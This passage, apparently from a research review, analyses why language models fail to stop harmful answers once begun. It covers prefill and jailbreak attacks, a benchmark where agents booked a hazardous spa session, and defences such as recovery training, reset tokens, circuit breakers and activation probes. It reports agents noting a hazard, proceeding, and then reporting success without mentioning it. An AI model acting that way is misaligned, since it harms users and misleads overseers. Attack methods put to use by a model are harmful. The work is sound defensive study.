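Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 office tasks in which no single screen is harmful but the combination is. In one, a colleague asks the agent, a model that operates the computer, to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another says that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent has to connect the two facts before it confirms the booking. Each task also has a harmless version, such as one where the water is cool enough, and a version in which the user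 states the hazard in one sentence.

The table shows how often four models carried out the harmful step.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning, hazard stated by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.6% | 40.4% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.0% | 51.9% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 70.9% | 17.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.6% | 47.3% | 1.6% |

Reasoning clearly helped in these tasks, where the model has to work out the harm. In the chat tests, most of the harm was already apparent in the request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a test on text. Models avoided harmful requests in 100% of cases when the request appeared in full, but in only 52% to 60% when they had to piece it together from separate statements.

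Agents sometimes worked out the harm in their reasoning and went ahead anyway. In 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, the later DeepSeek model stated the conflict in its reasoning before confirming the step. Three other models did so in roughly 50% to 69% of theirs. The agents then usually reported success without mentioning the problem.

These percentages cover only the runs that ended in harm. Across all runs at its default setting, the later DeepSeek model carried out the harm in about 15% and stopped to ask in 52%, nearly always after stating the conflict. When it stated the conflict, it stopped about four times as often as it went ahead.

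Zhou and colleagues also asked the DeepSeek models about the same pages outside the task. With reasoning on, the models' answer was to stop in 90% to 97% of harmful cases and 9% to 15% of harmless ones. In 81% to 89% of the cases where the models carried out the harm, their answer outside the task was to stop.

The timing of the question mattered. In another test, the researchers paused the earlier DeepSeek model at the last page before the booking and asked whether the step should go ahead. It answered no in 29% to 45% of harmful cases when the fact about the person was in the booking site's record, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. By the time an agent has to act, it may therefore no longer recognise the harm, or may never have recognised it. Asking the question reduced harmful bookings by only 5 percentage points without reasoning and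 12 with it.

Part of the problem is unrelated to safety, because agents seem to make poor use of anything they have only read on a page. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the hazards with budget limits shown only on screen, the earlier DeepSeek model exceeded the limits in 100% of runs without reasoning and 93% with it.

The models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but they also completed less of the harmless work. Claude Opus 5.5 caused no harm and finished 78.4% of the harmless tasks. GPT-6.1-sol, at its higher reasoning setting, caused harm in 0.2% of runs and finished only 24.2% of the harmless tasks, mostly because it ran out of steps. An agent can therefore have a low rate of harm because it stopped for a good reason or because it never reached the decision.

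### Writing the decision first

If a model can describe a danger in its chain of thought without settling what to do about it, one remedy is to make it write down a decision. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write two lines before its answer. The first assesses what the user wants, and the second reads either "comply" or "refuse". The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages.

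The training is simple because the decision is a single word. Each practice conversation grows from a request already known to be harmful or harmless, so a program can check whether the model chose the right word in the final turn. No other model has to judge the reply. (A second version uses a judge and allows a third option, redirecting the user to something safe.)

Averaged over five sets of attacks, the share of safe responses rose from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. Attacks written by people remained harder to stop, and Llama responded safely to 58.5% of them. On one test of harmless requests, refusals also rose, from 30.0% to 54.4% in Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% in Qwen.

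Most of the benefit came from the decision, not the assessment before it. Training without the decision line reduced safety more than any other change the researchers tried, and left Llama less safe against human attackers than it was with no defence. Training without the assessment reduced safety much less, though the model placed its refusals less accurately.

The researchers also overwrote the models' written decision. When they changed it to "refuse", even models without the special training gave safe replies every time. When they changed it to "comply", the untrained models became much less safe, while the trained models remained far safer than the untrained ones. Training had therefore changed how the models wrote the reply as well as which word they chose, and the written decision did not fully control the outcome.

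In a final test, the researchers left "refuse" in place and inserted the opening of a harmful reply after it. A few tokens removed most of the protection in the untrained models. The trained Llama model's safety declined only after many more tokens, but the trained Qwen model did just slightly better than the untrained one.

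## How well does the race model fit language models?

The race model's predictions for a chat model depend on what counts as the stop signal. It could be the harmful request, which arrives before the answer begins, or harmful content in the answer, which appears while the model is writing. Either choice explains some of what models do but conflicts with the evidence from prefills.

### If the request is the stop signal

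People who see the stop signal together with the arrow usually manage not to press the key. A chat model has a further advantage, because it reads the whole request before it writes anything. Its stop process could finish before its go process has produced a token, so a simple race model predicts that the chat model will refuse nearly every harmful request it recognises.

This is roughly right for plain requests. Five of the six models in Kwon's tests refused at least 98% of them. Large models also do well on a text version of the go/no-go task. *CogBattery* (2026) compares language models with people on psychological tests. None of its nine models with at least 27 billion parameters responded when it should have held back, whereas people did so 21.4% of the time. The text version has no time pressure, so these results show that large models can follow a rule about when not to respond, but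 they aren't evidence for or against a race.

Prefills are harder to explain with the race model. If the stop process has finished by the end of the prompt, text added at the start of the answer should come too late to prevent a refusal. But when Kwon tried six agreeable openings on Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals fell from 100% to between 0% and 37%.

The race model still fits poorly if we redefine the stop process as finishing only when the model writes the first word of a refusal. Under that definition, a prefill makes the go process win because someone else has already written the first words of the answer. Every prefilled opening should then work equally well, and the model should not refuse later. But some openings worked better than others, and models that complete a harmful sentence often refuse in the next one.

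### If harmful content is the stop signal

When harmful content appears in the answer, researchers have a natural way to measure the delay and the stop time. The delay is the number of tokens before that content, and the stop time is the number of tokens from there to the refusal. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the word puzzle included the word "bomb", and the refusal came a sentence later.

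If the stop process runs at its own speed, harmful content at token 200 should lead to a refusal as quickly and as often as harmful content at token 20. The model should also be more likely to have stopped as more time passes after the harmful content appears, because the stop process has had longer to finish.

Long prefills show the opposite. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Gemma 2 almost never refused after a 500-token harmful prefill, even though the stop process would have had hundreds of tokens in which to finish.

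*Any-Depth Alignment* gives some evidence that models detect the harm in planted text. The study took harmful and harmless answers from two existing datasets, inserted a template token at different depths and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it processed them. The template token's activations separated the two kinds of answer more clearly the deeper it was inserted, while activations at the last ordinary token became harder to separate. So the evidence of harm accumulates, and the model can combine it at a template token but may not do so at ordinary tokens.

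### Delay, strong responses and independence

The race model predicts that stopping becomes less likely the later the stop signal arrives. Refusal-depth curves are consistent with this, since refusals become less likely as the compliant prefill gets longer, but they are weak support. A prefill adds compliant text without delaying the request, which serves as the stop signal, and any theory in which models tend to continue what they have started predicts the same decline.

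The race model also predicts that the responses people fail to stop come from the fastest go processes. In the American study of child development, Bissett and colleagues found that responses participants failed to stop took 456 ms on average, compared with 543 ms for ordinary responses. A chat model has no comparable response time, so the nearest counterpart is how strongly it favours complying.

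Next-token probabilities can't measure the tendency to comply separately from the tendency to refuse. A model that gives 90% to words of compliance has at most 10% left for words of refusal, so failed refusals would start from a strong tendency to comply simply because the probabilities sum to 100%. A fair test needs a separate measure, such as how readily the model answers a harmless request on the same topic and in the same form. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote such pairs of harmful and harmless requests for their roleplay study, though they used them mainly to compare activations.

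Context independence, the assumption that the stop signal leaves the go process unchanged, is difficult to test for another reason. Psychologists compare trials with and without a stop signal, but when the request is the signal, removing the harm also changes what the model has to write. Using a base model for the comparison is an imperfect substitute. Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models and their base versions predict similar tokens once a harmful answer is under way. Context independence would produce this result, but so would the absence of any stop process.

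*When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026) cites Logan and Cowan's theory as background for a controller that evaluates a language model's quick answer to a maths problem and either releases it or replaces it with the result of slower reasoning. On 5,000 test problems, the controller used slow reasoning 8.2% of the time and raised accuracy from 47.9% to 48.9%. The system does not involve a race, because the quick answer is complete before the controller evaluates it.

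### Why the two processes can't be independent

In an independent race, a faster go process wins more often but does not slow the stop process down. A language model has only one set of next-token probabilities, which must add up to 1. Suppose just two words are possible, one that continues to comply and one that begins a refusal. The model gives them raw scores *a* and *b*, and converts these into probabilities:

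P(refusal word) = 1 / (1 + e^(*a* − *b*))

If the scores *a* and *b* are equal, the refusal word has a probability of 50%. If *a* then rises by 2 and *b* stays the same, that probability drops to 12%. Raising the probability of compliance therefore lowers the probability of refusal at the same token.

The software then adds the token it picks to the input. A compliant token usually makes further compliance more likely, because the model tends to continue what it has already written. If each compliant token widens the gap between *a* and *b* by 0.5, the probability of the refusal word falls from 50% at the first token to 38%, 27%, 18% and 12% at the next four. Kwon's tests on base models suggest that most of this effect comes from ordinary text prediction.

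Stochastic independence has no clear meaning here either, because there are no separate go and stop times that could be correlated or uncorrelated. Given the same text, the model computes the same probabilities every time. The only randomness is in the software's draw of a token, and that single draw decides between complying and refusing.

In people, too, going and stopping are only approximately independent. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* argues that they can draw on the same limited capacity. In the interactive race that Schall describes, however, the go and stop units hardly affect each other until late in the stop process, whereas in a language model going and stopping compete at every token.

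Keeping the race model but letting the signal change the go process in any way would not help, because the model would then fit any result. A replacement must specify how the chance of refusing changes.

### A chance of refusing at each token

The simplest replacement has no runners. At each token the model has some chance *h* of turning to a refusal, given that it has not already done so. If *h* stays constant, the chance that it refuses within *n* tokens is

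P(refusal within *n* tokens) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

With *h* at 2%, the model has an 18% chance of refusing within 10 tokens, about a 64% chance within 50 (1 − 0.98^50), and a 98% chance within 200.

A constant *h* would mean that the model never becomes committed. After 100 compliant tokens, its chance of refusing in the next 50 would still be 64%. Refusal-depth curves fall, so *h* must fall as the compliant text grows. The general formula for the chance of refusing in the *n* tokens after a prefill of *k* tokens is

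P(refusal) = 1 − [1 − *h*(*k*+1)] × [1 − *h*(*k*+2)] × … × [1 − *h*(*k*+*n*)]

*Any-Depth Alignment* counted refusals in the 50 tokens after a prefill, so we can roughly estimate *h* from those counts. The figures below are for one set of harmful requests, AdvBench.

| Model | Prefilled tokens | Refused within 50 tokens | Constant *h* that would give this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most models tested | 25 | Under 10% | Under 0.2% |
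| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | Under 25% | Under 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 0.4% | 0.008% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to refuse partway through | 500 | 58.1% | 1.7% |

The extra training raised Gemma's chance of refusing at each token about 200-fold. This estimate assumes that the chance is the same for all requests and all 50 tokens, which is unlikely.

If *h* falls as the model complies, a long prefill makes a refusal less likely. Suppose *h* is 10% at the first token and halves with every ten compliant tokens. Without a prefill, the model refuses in 78% of its answers. After a prefill of 30 tokens, *h* starts at 1.25%, and the model refuses in only 17% of answers, however long they run. With a constant *h*, a long enough answer would almost always end in a refusal.

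*h* could jump when a sentence ends. Suppose it is 0.1% at each of the 20 tokens in a sentence and 30% at the first token of the next. Then 2% of answers turn to a refusal during the sentence, and 31% have done so one token later. A constant *h* of about 1.8% would give the same total, so an average would hide the jump. Kim and colleagues did not calculate *h*, but the late refusals they found, and the longer delays when they told models not to end the sentence, suggest a jump of this kind.

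The average *h* can also fall when *h* stays constant for each request. If *h* is always 10% for half of the requests and always zero for the rest, the average is 5% at the first token. After 20 compliant tokens it is 1.1%, because the model has already refused most of the requests in the 10% group, and these no longer count towards the average. A prefill avoids this problem by giving every request the same number of compliant tokens, but another model usually wrote those tokens.

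### Why the halfway depth is not a stop time

The depth at which refusals fall to 50% can't be taken as the model's stop-signal reaction time. Even in people, the equivalent delay doesn't determine the stop time. Someone with a median go time of 300 ms and a stop time of 200 ms fails half the time at a delay of 100 ms, but so does someone with a median go time of 500 ms and a stop time of 400 ms. We have to know the go time to tell them apart, and a language model's compliant answer has no single go time because there is no single moment at which it is complete.

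A halfway depth can also exist when stopping takes no time. In the example where *h* starts at 10% and halves every ten tokens, refusals fall to 50% with a prefill of about 11 tokens. No process in the example lasts 11 tokens, because at each token the model either turns to a refusal or carries on. The halfway depth depends on how high *h* starts and how quickly it falls.

### Three kinds of failure

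The race model is more useful for classifying failures, because a person can fail to stop either when the stop process never starts or when it finishes too late. With a keypress, both failures look the same. *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures* (Matzke, Love and Heathcote, 2016) describes one statistical method for separating them. Researchers can also use a task that requires a longer movement.

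Hannah, Muralidharan and Aron (2022), in *Failing to attend versus failing to stop*, asked people to move a computer mouse to a target, a movement that took about 400 ms. If the cursor left its starting point but halted on the way, the stop process had started but finished late. If the cursor reached the target despite ample time to stop, the stop process had probably never started. Estimates from these movements agreed well with those from statistical models. However, Hannah and colleagues excluded people whose failed stops were slower than their ordinary responses, so the remaining participants already fitted one of the race model's predictions.

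A refusal partway through an answer is like the cursor halting before it reaches the target. A completed answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have missed the harm or may have recognised it and continued anyway. The second case can arise because refusal becomes less likely as the answer grows, whereas a moving hand can stop anywhere before the target. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of harm recognition as well as the answer.

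| Failure | Harm recognition | Cases that seem to fit |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Absent throughout | Agents that never connect two facts that are dangerous together; some requests hidden in code |
| Late signal | Appears during the answer | The word puzzle given to Claude 3.5 Haiku; possibly reworded requests |
| Timely signal, outweighed | Present before the answer | Prefills; probably unfinished sentences and demands for a one-letter answer |

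Prefills are the clearest case of a harm signal being outweighed. The cases marked "possibly" and "probably" depend on incomplete measurements. For reworded requests, the harm signal was weak before the answer and strong during it, but by then the model was processing its own harmful text. The study of unfinished sentences did not track harm recognition token by token. Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure harm recognition either. However, the one-letter format had a similar effect inside the models for biology, chemistry and computer security questions, even though refusal rates differed widely between these subjects, so a failure to recognise particular topics is an unlikely explanation.

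Roleplay does not fit neatly into any of these groups. The model registers the harm while it reads the request, but most of the signal has faded by the start of its turn. With a prefill, a strong signal is present at that point, but the planted words outweigh it. Chowdhury and colleagues saw a similar weakening with automatically generated roleplay prompts, so the effect is not limited to the scenarios they wrote themselves. The clinical requests that Gemma answered in the study by Hauke and colleagues may belong with roleplay, because concern appeared inside the model without any refusal language.

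*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes failures to refuse mainly to poor control of behaviour rather than failure to recognise harm. Activity related to monitoring, evaluation and negation when models refused, but shifted towards planning and carrying out procedures when they failed to refuse. However, a refusal and a set of instructions are very different texts, so some of this contrast would appear whatever caused the failure.

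### Models that do not write from left to right

Ordinary chat models fix the words of an answer in order, starting with the first. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks, predict a word for every blank at once, fix a few of the predictions and repeat, so they can fix the last word of an answer before the first.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used this to test whether early words matter because of their place in the answer or because the model fixes them early. They put a phrase agreeing to help at different places in a blank 128-token answer and had two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, fill in the rest. The table shows how often the answers were unsafe.

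| Position of the planted phrase | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| At the start | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| An eighth of the way through | 71.9% | 31.6% |
| A quarter of the way through | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway through | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 29.7% | 5.1% |

A phrase's position in the answer matters a great deal, but it isn't the only factor. In LLaDA, a phrase three quarters of the way through the answer still raised the unsafe rate from 1.3% to 29.7%. The model had that phrase as input while it chose all the words before it, which could not happen in a model that writes from left to right. In Dream, a late phrase had a small effect.

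Diffusion also produces something closer to a real race. A refusal word can be the leading candidate for a blank and lose its lead before the model fixes a word there. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word led in at least one of the first 16 positions, but the model fixed a refusal word in only 4.1% of them. It fixed one in 98% of safe answers. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21.3 steps in safe answers and 7.4 in unsafe ones.

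The 98% may overstate how often an unsafe answer came close to being a refusal. Wang and colleagues selected refusal words partly by comparing each model with its base version, and Dream's list includes "really" and "information", which could be leading candidates for reasons unrelated to refusal. The researchers' intervention provides better evidence. When they made the models fix in place a refusal word that had stayed strong for three steps, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 26.5% to 12.75% in Dream and from 40.5% to 34.0% in LLaDA. Some unsafe answers therefore seem to result from a refusal that lost its lead, but most of LLaDA's do not.

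For each blank, this race ends at a definite step, when the model fixes a word. But refusal and compliance share one set of probabilities for that blank, so they are no more independent than in an ordinary chat model.

### An experiment that could refute the race account

A harmless stop signal would give the cleanest test, because researchers could remove the signal without changing the text. Suppose they tell a model to write a long recipe, but to stop and write a set sentence as soon as sugar is mentioned. They let it write 20, 80 or 320 tokens and then insert a mention of sugar. For comparison, they give the model the same text but tell it to stop at cinnamon, which never appears, so the mention of sugar is no longer a stop signal.

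The researchers would sample about 100 continuations from each point after the mention of sugar. Yamaguchi and colleagues used ten per point to find where reasoning models settle on refusing. Ten would be too few here, since an *h* of 2% produces only about two stops among ten continuations of ten tokens each.

Let *s* be the number of tokens since sugar appeared and *k* the total number in the answer so far, and let *B* be 1 at the start of a sentence and 0 elsewhere. The researchers could then fit

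ln[*h* / (1 − *h*)] = *α*(*s*) + *βk* + *γB*

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same type of model for agents that decide at each step whether to make a claim or wait. Here, *α*(*s*) describes how stopping changes after the signal, *β* the effect of the answer's length, and *γ* the effect of a sentence boundary.

If the stop process is independent of the answer, *β* should be zero. In that case, inserting sugar 300 tokens later should make the model stop 300 tokens later and change nothing else. If a longer answer makes the model more committed, *β* should be negative. A clearly negative *β* would refute the independent race model for this task.

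The cinnamon condition tests context independence. At each token, researchers would remove the words that begin the stopping sentence from the model's predictions and rescale the remaining probabilities to total 100%. If sugar starts a stop process without affecting the go process, these probabilities should be the same under both instructions. If they differ, the signal has changed how the model continues the recipe.

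Some answers will end before the model stops itself, and leaving them out would bias the results. Colonius and colleagues show that estimating human stop times raises the same mathematical problem as medical studies in which some patients leave before the outcome is known. An answer that ends after 30 tokens should count as 30 tokens without a stop, not as proof that the model would never have stopped. This assumes that answers that end early are otherwise like the rest.

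The researchers could then repeat the test with questions whose answers start out harmless and turn harmful at a known point. Length would be harder to separate from harm in these answers, because a longer answer usually contains more harmful text. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) had a similar problem with agents that keep searching after useless results. The number of useless results in a row equals the total number of results unless an earlier one was useful, so the paper's analysis depends on cases with an earlier useful result. Adding harmless passages of varying length between the harmful ones would separate length from harm in the same way. A probe for harm at every token would help show whether a failure came from a missing, late or outweighed signal.

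A *β* near zero would not prove that a model contains separate go and stop processes. A single process would give the same result if its chance of stopping depended only on the time since the signal.

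## Can a model be made to stop after it has begun to comply?

Chat models rarely stop unaided once a harmful answer is well under way, but several methods make stopping more likely. Some train the model to refuse even when its answer already contains harmful text. Some disrupt the activations that a harmful answer depends on. Others repeat the signal to stop partway through the answer, or remove harmful text after the model has written it.

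These descriptions cover only what a method changes directly. Refusing and complying share one set of probabilities, so changing one also changes the other. Two simpler methods had mixed results. Adding the harm direction to the activations repeats the harm signal, but it led models to refuse many harmless requests. Training on abrupt refusals helped with only some kinds of unfinished sentence.

### Training on answers that recover

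Qi and colleagues start from a gap in ordinary safety training. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to request *x* is a product:

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first word. Suppose a model gives that word a probability of 0.1% and is then certain to continue. It will give the harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts on average when it writes the first word itself, but every time if someone else writes that word for it.

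To lower the later probabilities as well, Qi and colleagues built examples from a harmful request, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusal follows directly after the cut, even in the middle of a sentence, so the result is not natural English. In half of the cases *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. They used 256 sets of request, answer and refusal, mixed with harmless requests that the original model had answered. Training minimised the average of

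0.2 × [−ln P(refusal | *x*, first *k* tokens of *h*)] + 0.8 × [−ln P(original answer | harmless request)]

The first term raises the probability of the refusal without teaching the model to write the harmful opening. The second keeps the model's ordinary answers unchanged.

The training reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful tokens planted, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. It also made the model more resistant to some attacks that leave it to write its own opening. The success rate of one such attack, which adds a computer-optimised string to the request, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set. The quality of ordinary answers dropped only slightly.

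### How far recovery training reaches

Those tests stopped at 40 planted tokens, well within the range of the training. *Any-Depth Alignment* later used 500 planted tokens to test a version of Gemma 2 that had been given recovery training. This version refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, whereas the original model almost never refused. The training therefore has some effect far beyond the depths it covered, but it no longer reliably stops most harmful answers.

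The protection can also be easy to lose. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the same model's refusal rate at 100 tokens dropped from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made Llama 2 more durable under harmless training, so durability may depend on the model or on whether the test includes a prefill.

The position of harmful text in an answer matters as well as its depth. Lyu and colleagues found that recovery training made harmful text planted at the start of an answer much less successful, but protected poorly against harmful text inserted elsewhere, such as partway through a refusal. Training with insertions at varied positions gave better protection against these later insertions and worked about as well against harmful openings. A model can apparently learn to recover in one familiar situation without learning to stop whenever its answer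 turns harmful.

Training that does not target prefills gives only partial protection against them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained five models to resist jailbreaks in the prompt, then prefilled the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. The average success rate of these prefills fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but for Llama 3 8B it was still between 83.5% and 87.5%. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* tried to provide the training that later tokens miss, but prefills succeeded 44.5% of the time on Qwen3-8B, compared with 47.4% for the uncompromised model.

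### Starting the answer again

When a model refuses partway through a harmful answer, the harmful text it has already written stays in the response. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to abandon a harmful answer and start again. The model writes a reset token followed by a safe answer, and the software returns only what comes after the token, so the user does not see the abandoned text. That text remains in the model's input, however, and the model still has to overcome its commitment to the harmful answer in order to write the token.

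The training had two stages. In the first, the model received a request and the opening of an unsafe answer, long enough for a safety classifier to flag it, and learned to write the reset token and then a safe answer. After this stage, Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of the test requests. In the second stage, the model learned from ranked pairs of answers. An unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer ranked above an unsafe answer that continued without a reset, and a safe answer ranked above one that reset needlessly and then became unsafe. After this stage, Llama reset on 49.9% of requests.

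With the reset token, Llama gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of plain harmful requests, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without the token. When the answer was prefilled with an agreement to help, the rate fell from 85.0% to 2.6% in Llama and from 50.4% to 11.6% in a smaller Gemma model. Attacks that searched for a prompt to prevent the reset still succeeded against Llama 21.0% of the time.

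The prefill was short and expressed agreement, so these results do not show that the model would detect harm that first appears hundreds of tokens into an answer. In one example, Llama writes "Sure," and resets immediately, before writing anything harmful, so it must be responding to the request, perhaps together with the sign that it is about to comply.

Many of the resets were unnecessary. Llama reset on about half of the test requests, although the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of them. On these requests, resetting delayed the first useful token by about a second and lowered the rate of useful output by about 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks, so most users would not notice a delay.

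Resets are also a problem for services that display text as the model writes it. Because there is no way to tell in advance whether a reset will happen, the service has to either hold the answer back or, if a reset happens, delete words that the user may already have read.

### Deleting only the harmful part

If a model has written several pages and only one sentence is harmful, starting again wastes most of the work. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets the model return to any point in its answer and replace the harmful part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this. The model writes one token for the type of problem and another for the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many tokens from the user's copy, and the model continues from there.

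A small buffer can hide the deletion if it holds at least as many tokens as the model deletes. If the software holds back the latest 30 tokens and the model deletes 50, the user will already have seen the first 20 deleted tokens.

Sel and colleagues first trained models on safe answers with harmful passages inserted, so each example showed how much to delete and how the answer should continue. They then used reinforcement learning on the models' own answers. A safe answer or a successful correction earned 1 point, an uncorrected harmful answer lost 1, and a needless deletion lost 0.5.

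Training Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models to delete text from their answers reduced the success rate of an attack that introduces harmful material after a harmless beginning from between 68% and 81% to between 3% and 7%. For plain harmful requests, the rate fell from about 25% to 1% or 2%. Blocking the deletion tokens in one trained model raised its rate on plain requests from 1% to 18%, close to the ordinary model's 24%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from correcting answers, though a model trained to rely on deletion may also behave oddly without it.

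The results for other attacks are harder to interpret. The four success rates that Sel and colleagues give for the ordinary model match, to the decimal, those that Qi and colleagues had reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat. If the figures come from that older model, some of the reported improvement may be due to a change of model.

### Disrupting the states behind a harmful answer

Circuit breakers weaken the go process. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that the activations that normally accompany harmful text no longer form. The model only has to become unable to continue the harmful answer, and it may produce gibberish instead of a refusal.

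The training compares the model's new activations with those of a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text it minimises

max(0, cos(*a*old, *a*new))

where *a* stands for the activations and cos for their cosine similarity. This pushes the new activations towards a right angle with the old ones. On ordinary text it minimises the distance ‖*a*old − *a*new‖, so that the model keeps working as before. Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from some examples and kept only the answers. Otherwise, a model with good safety training might have been in a refusing state, and the training would have disrupted the wrong activations.

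In the first results, prefills succeeded on 3.3% of requests to Llama 3 8B, down from 84.9%, and on 4.9% of requests to a Mistral model, down from 95.0%. The models' scores for general ability hardly changed.

Later tests were less favourable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used reinforcement learning to search for attacks suited to each defence, and reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on a standard set of harmful requests. A determined attacker can therefore defeat them, but this test did not measure how well they withstand a simple prefill. In the tests by Sel and colleagues, circuit breakers let through 13% to 18% of attacks that introduced harm partway through, and the models wrote incoherent text when the breakers took effect.

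### Repeating the start of the turn

The main method in *Any-Depth Alignment* leaves the model unchanged. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the answer so far. It adds the template tokens that normally open the model's turn to the end of the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original answer continues.

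This probably brings refusals back partly because it recreates the position where refusals usually begin in training. Unlike the template tokens at the start of the turn, the new tokens also come after the harmful text and can draw on it through attention.

The activations suggest that the inserted tokens draw on the harmful text. In most of the open models tested, a simple classifier using the activations at these tokens could tell harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy. The token that names the model's role often worked best. An inserted line break gave a much weaker signal, so interrupting the text is not enough on its own to produce a strong one. In one example from Gemma 2, features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted tokens.

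The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B refused after 500 planted tokens. The probe variant classifies the answer directly, so the last column shows how often it stopped an answer.

| Set of harmful requests | Unaided | Recovery training | Template tokens, model writes a refusal | Template tokens, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% | 90.8% | 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
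| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% | 93.6% | 100% |

Refusal rates also stayed high at other depths, up to 2,500 tokens. The researchers could not directly control Claude Sonnet 4's template, so they added another model turn after the prefill. The model then refused at least 90% of requests at every depth.

This variant depends on the model's own safety training and did less well with a distilled DeepSeek model. It cut the average success rate of four prompt-based attacks from 72% to 7.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 98% to 60% in a Mistral model.

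### Reading the signal without waiting for a refusal

The probe variant skips the trial refusal. The software inserts the template tokens, reads the activations at one of them in a middle layer, and passes those activations to a classifier trained to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. If the classifier flags the answer, the software stops it. This process is nearly independent of the model's choice of words, so commitment cannot prevent the stop, but it still depends on harm recognition.

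The near-perfect scores on planted text may overstate how well the probe detects harm. The paper's main text gives two existing datasets as the source of the training examples, but according to its appendix, the harmful ones came from a jailbroken GPT model. A jailbroken GPT model also wrote the planted answers in the test, so the probe could have learned something about that model's style as well as about harm.

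Prompt attacks are a better test because the models wrote their own answers. The average success rate fell from 76.5% to 2.0% in Gemma 2 and from 95% to 5% in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers checked each answer every 25 tokens and counted the attack as stopped if any check flagged the answer. Some of these answers may have contained usable harmful text before the first flag.

Further training can weaken the probe. After 1,000 steps of harmless training on Gemma 2, it still flagged over 99% of harmful answers with 100 planted tokens. But after 200 steps, one attack that writes fluent jailbreak prompts succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% before the training.

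### The cost of checking

Gemma 2 refused 14.0% of harmless requests containing alarming words before the researchers added any checks. On the same requests, the trial-refusal variant flagged 6.2% and the probe flagged 0.4%. The last two figures count only what the checks flagged, so they don't show that the method reduced the model's own refusals. On seven sets of mostly maths, coding and factual questions, neither variant flagged more than 1.8%. These results give little evidence about how often the checks would flag long, harmless answers on sensitive subjects, such as a medical explanation or a crime story.

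A trial refusal of up to 20 tokens every 100 tokens can make the model write up to 20% more text. The probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check, roughly the time to write one token, so checking every 25 tokens would add about 4% to the writing time. The time per check stays almost constant as the answer grows, while an external classifier that rereads the whole answer takes longer.

Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a test of the method, so it is uncertain how well it works on newer models or against attackers who know about the checks.

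### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main effect | Depth tested | Wrong refusals and related costs | Access needed | Has the user seen the harmful text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Strengthens the stop process | 40 tokens at first, later 500 | No increase in Gemma 2; higher in Llama 2 | Training the model | Yes, everything before the refusal |
| Reset token | Strengthens the stop process and undoes the answer | A short agreeable opening | Many needless resets on safety tests, almost none on ordinary tasks | Training the model and control of its output | No, if the service waits for the full answer |
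| Partial deletion | Strengthens the stop process and undoes part of the answer | Harm introduced partway through | General ability unchanged | Training the model and control of its output | No, if the buffer is long enough |
| Circuit breakers | Weaken the go process | Prefilled openings; harm introduced partway through | General ability almost unchanged; incoherent text when triggered | Training the model | Yes, up to the disruption |
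| Template tokens, trial refusal | Repeats the signal | Up to 2,500 tokens | 6.2% of harmless requests with alarming words flagged (Gemma 2) | Control of text generation | Up to the next check, unless the service holds text back |
| Template tokens, probe | Repeats the signal and stops the answer from outside | Up to 2,500 tokens | 0.4% of the same requests flagged | Control of text generation and access to activations | Up to the next check, unless the service holds text back |

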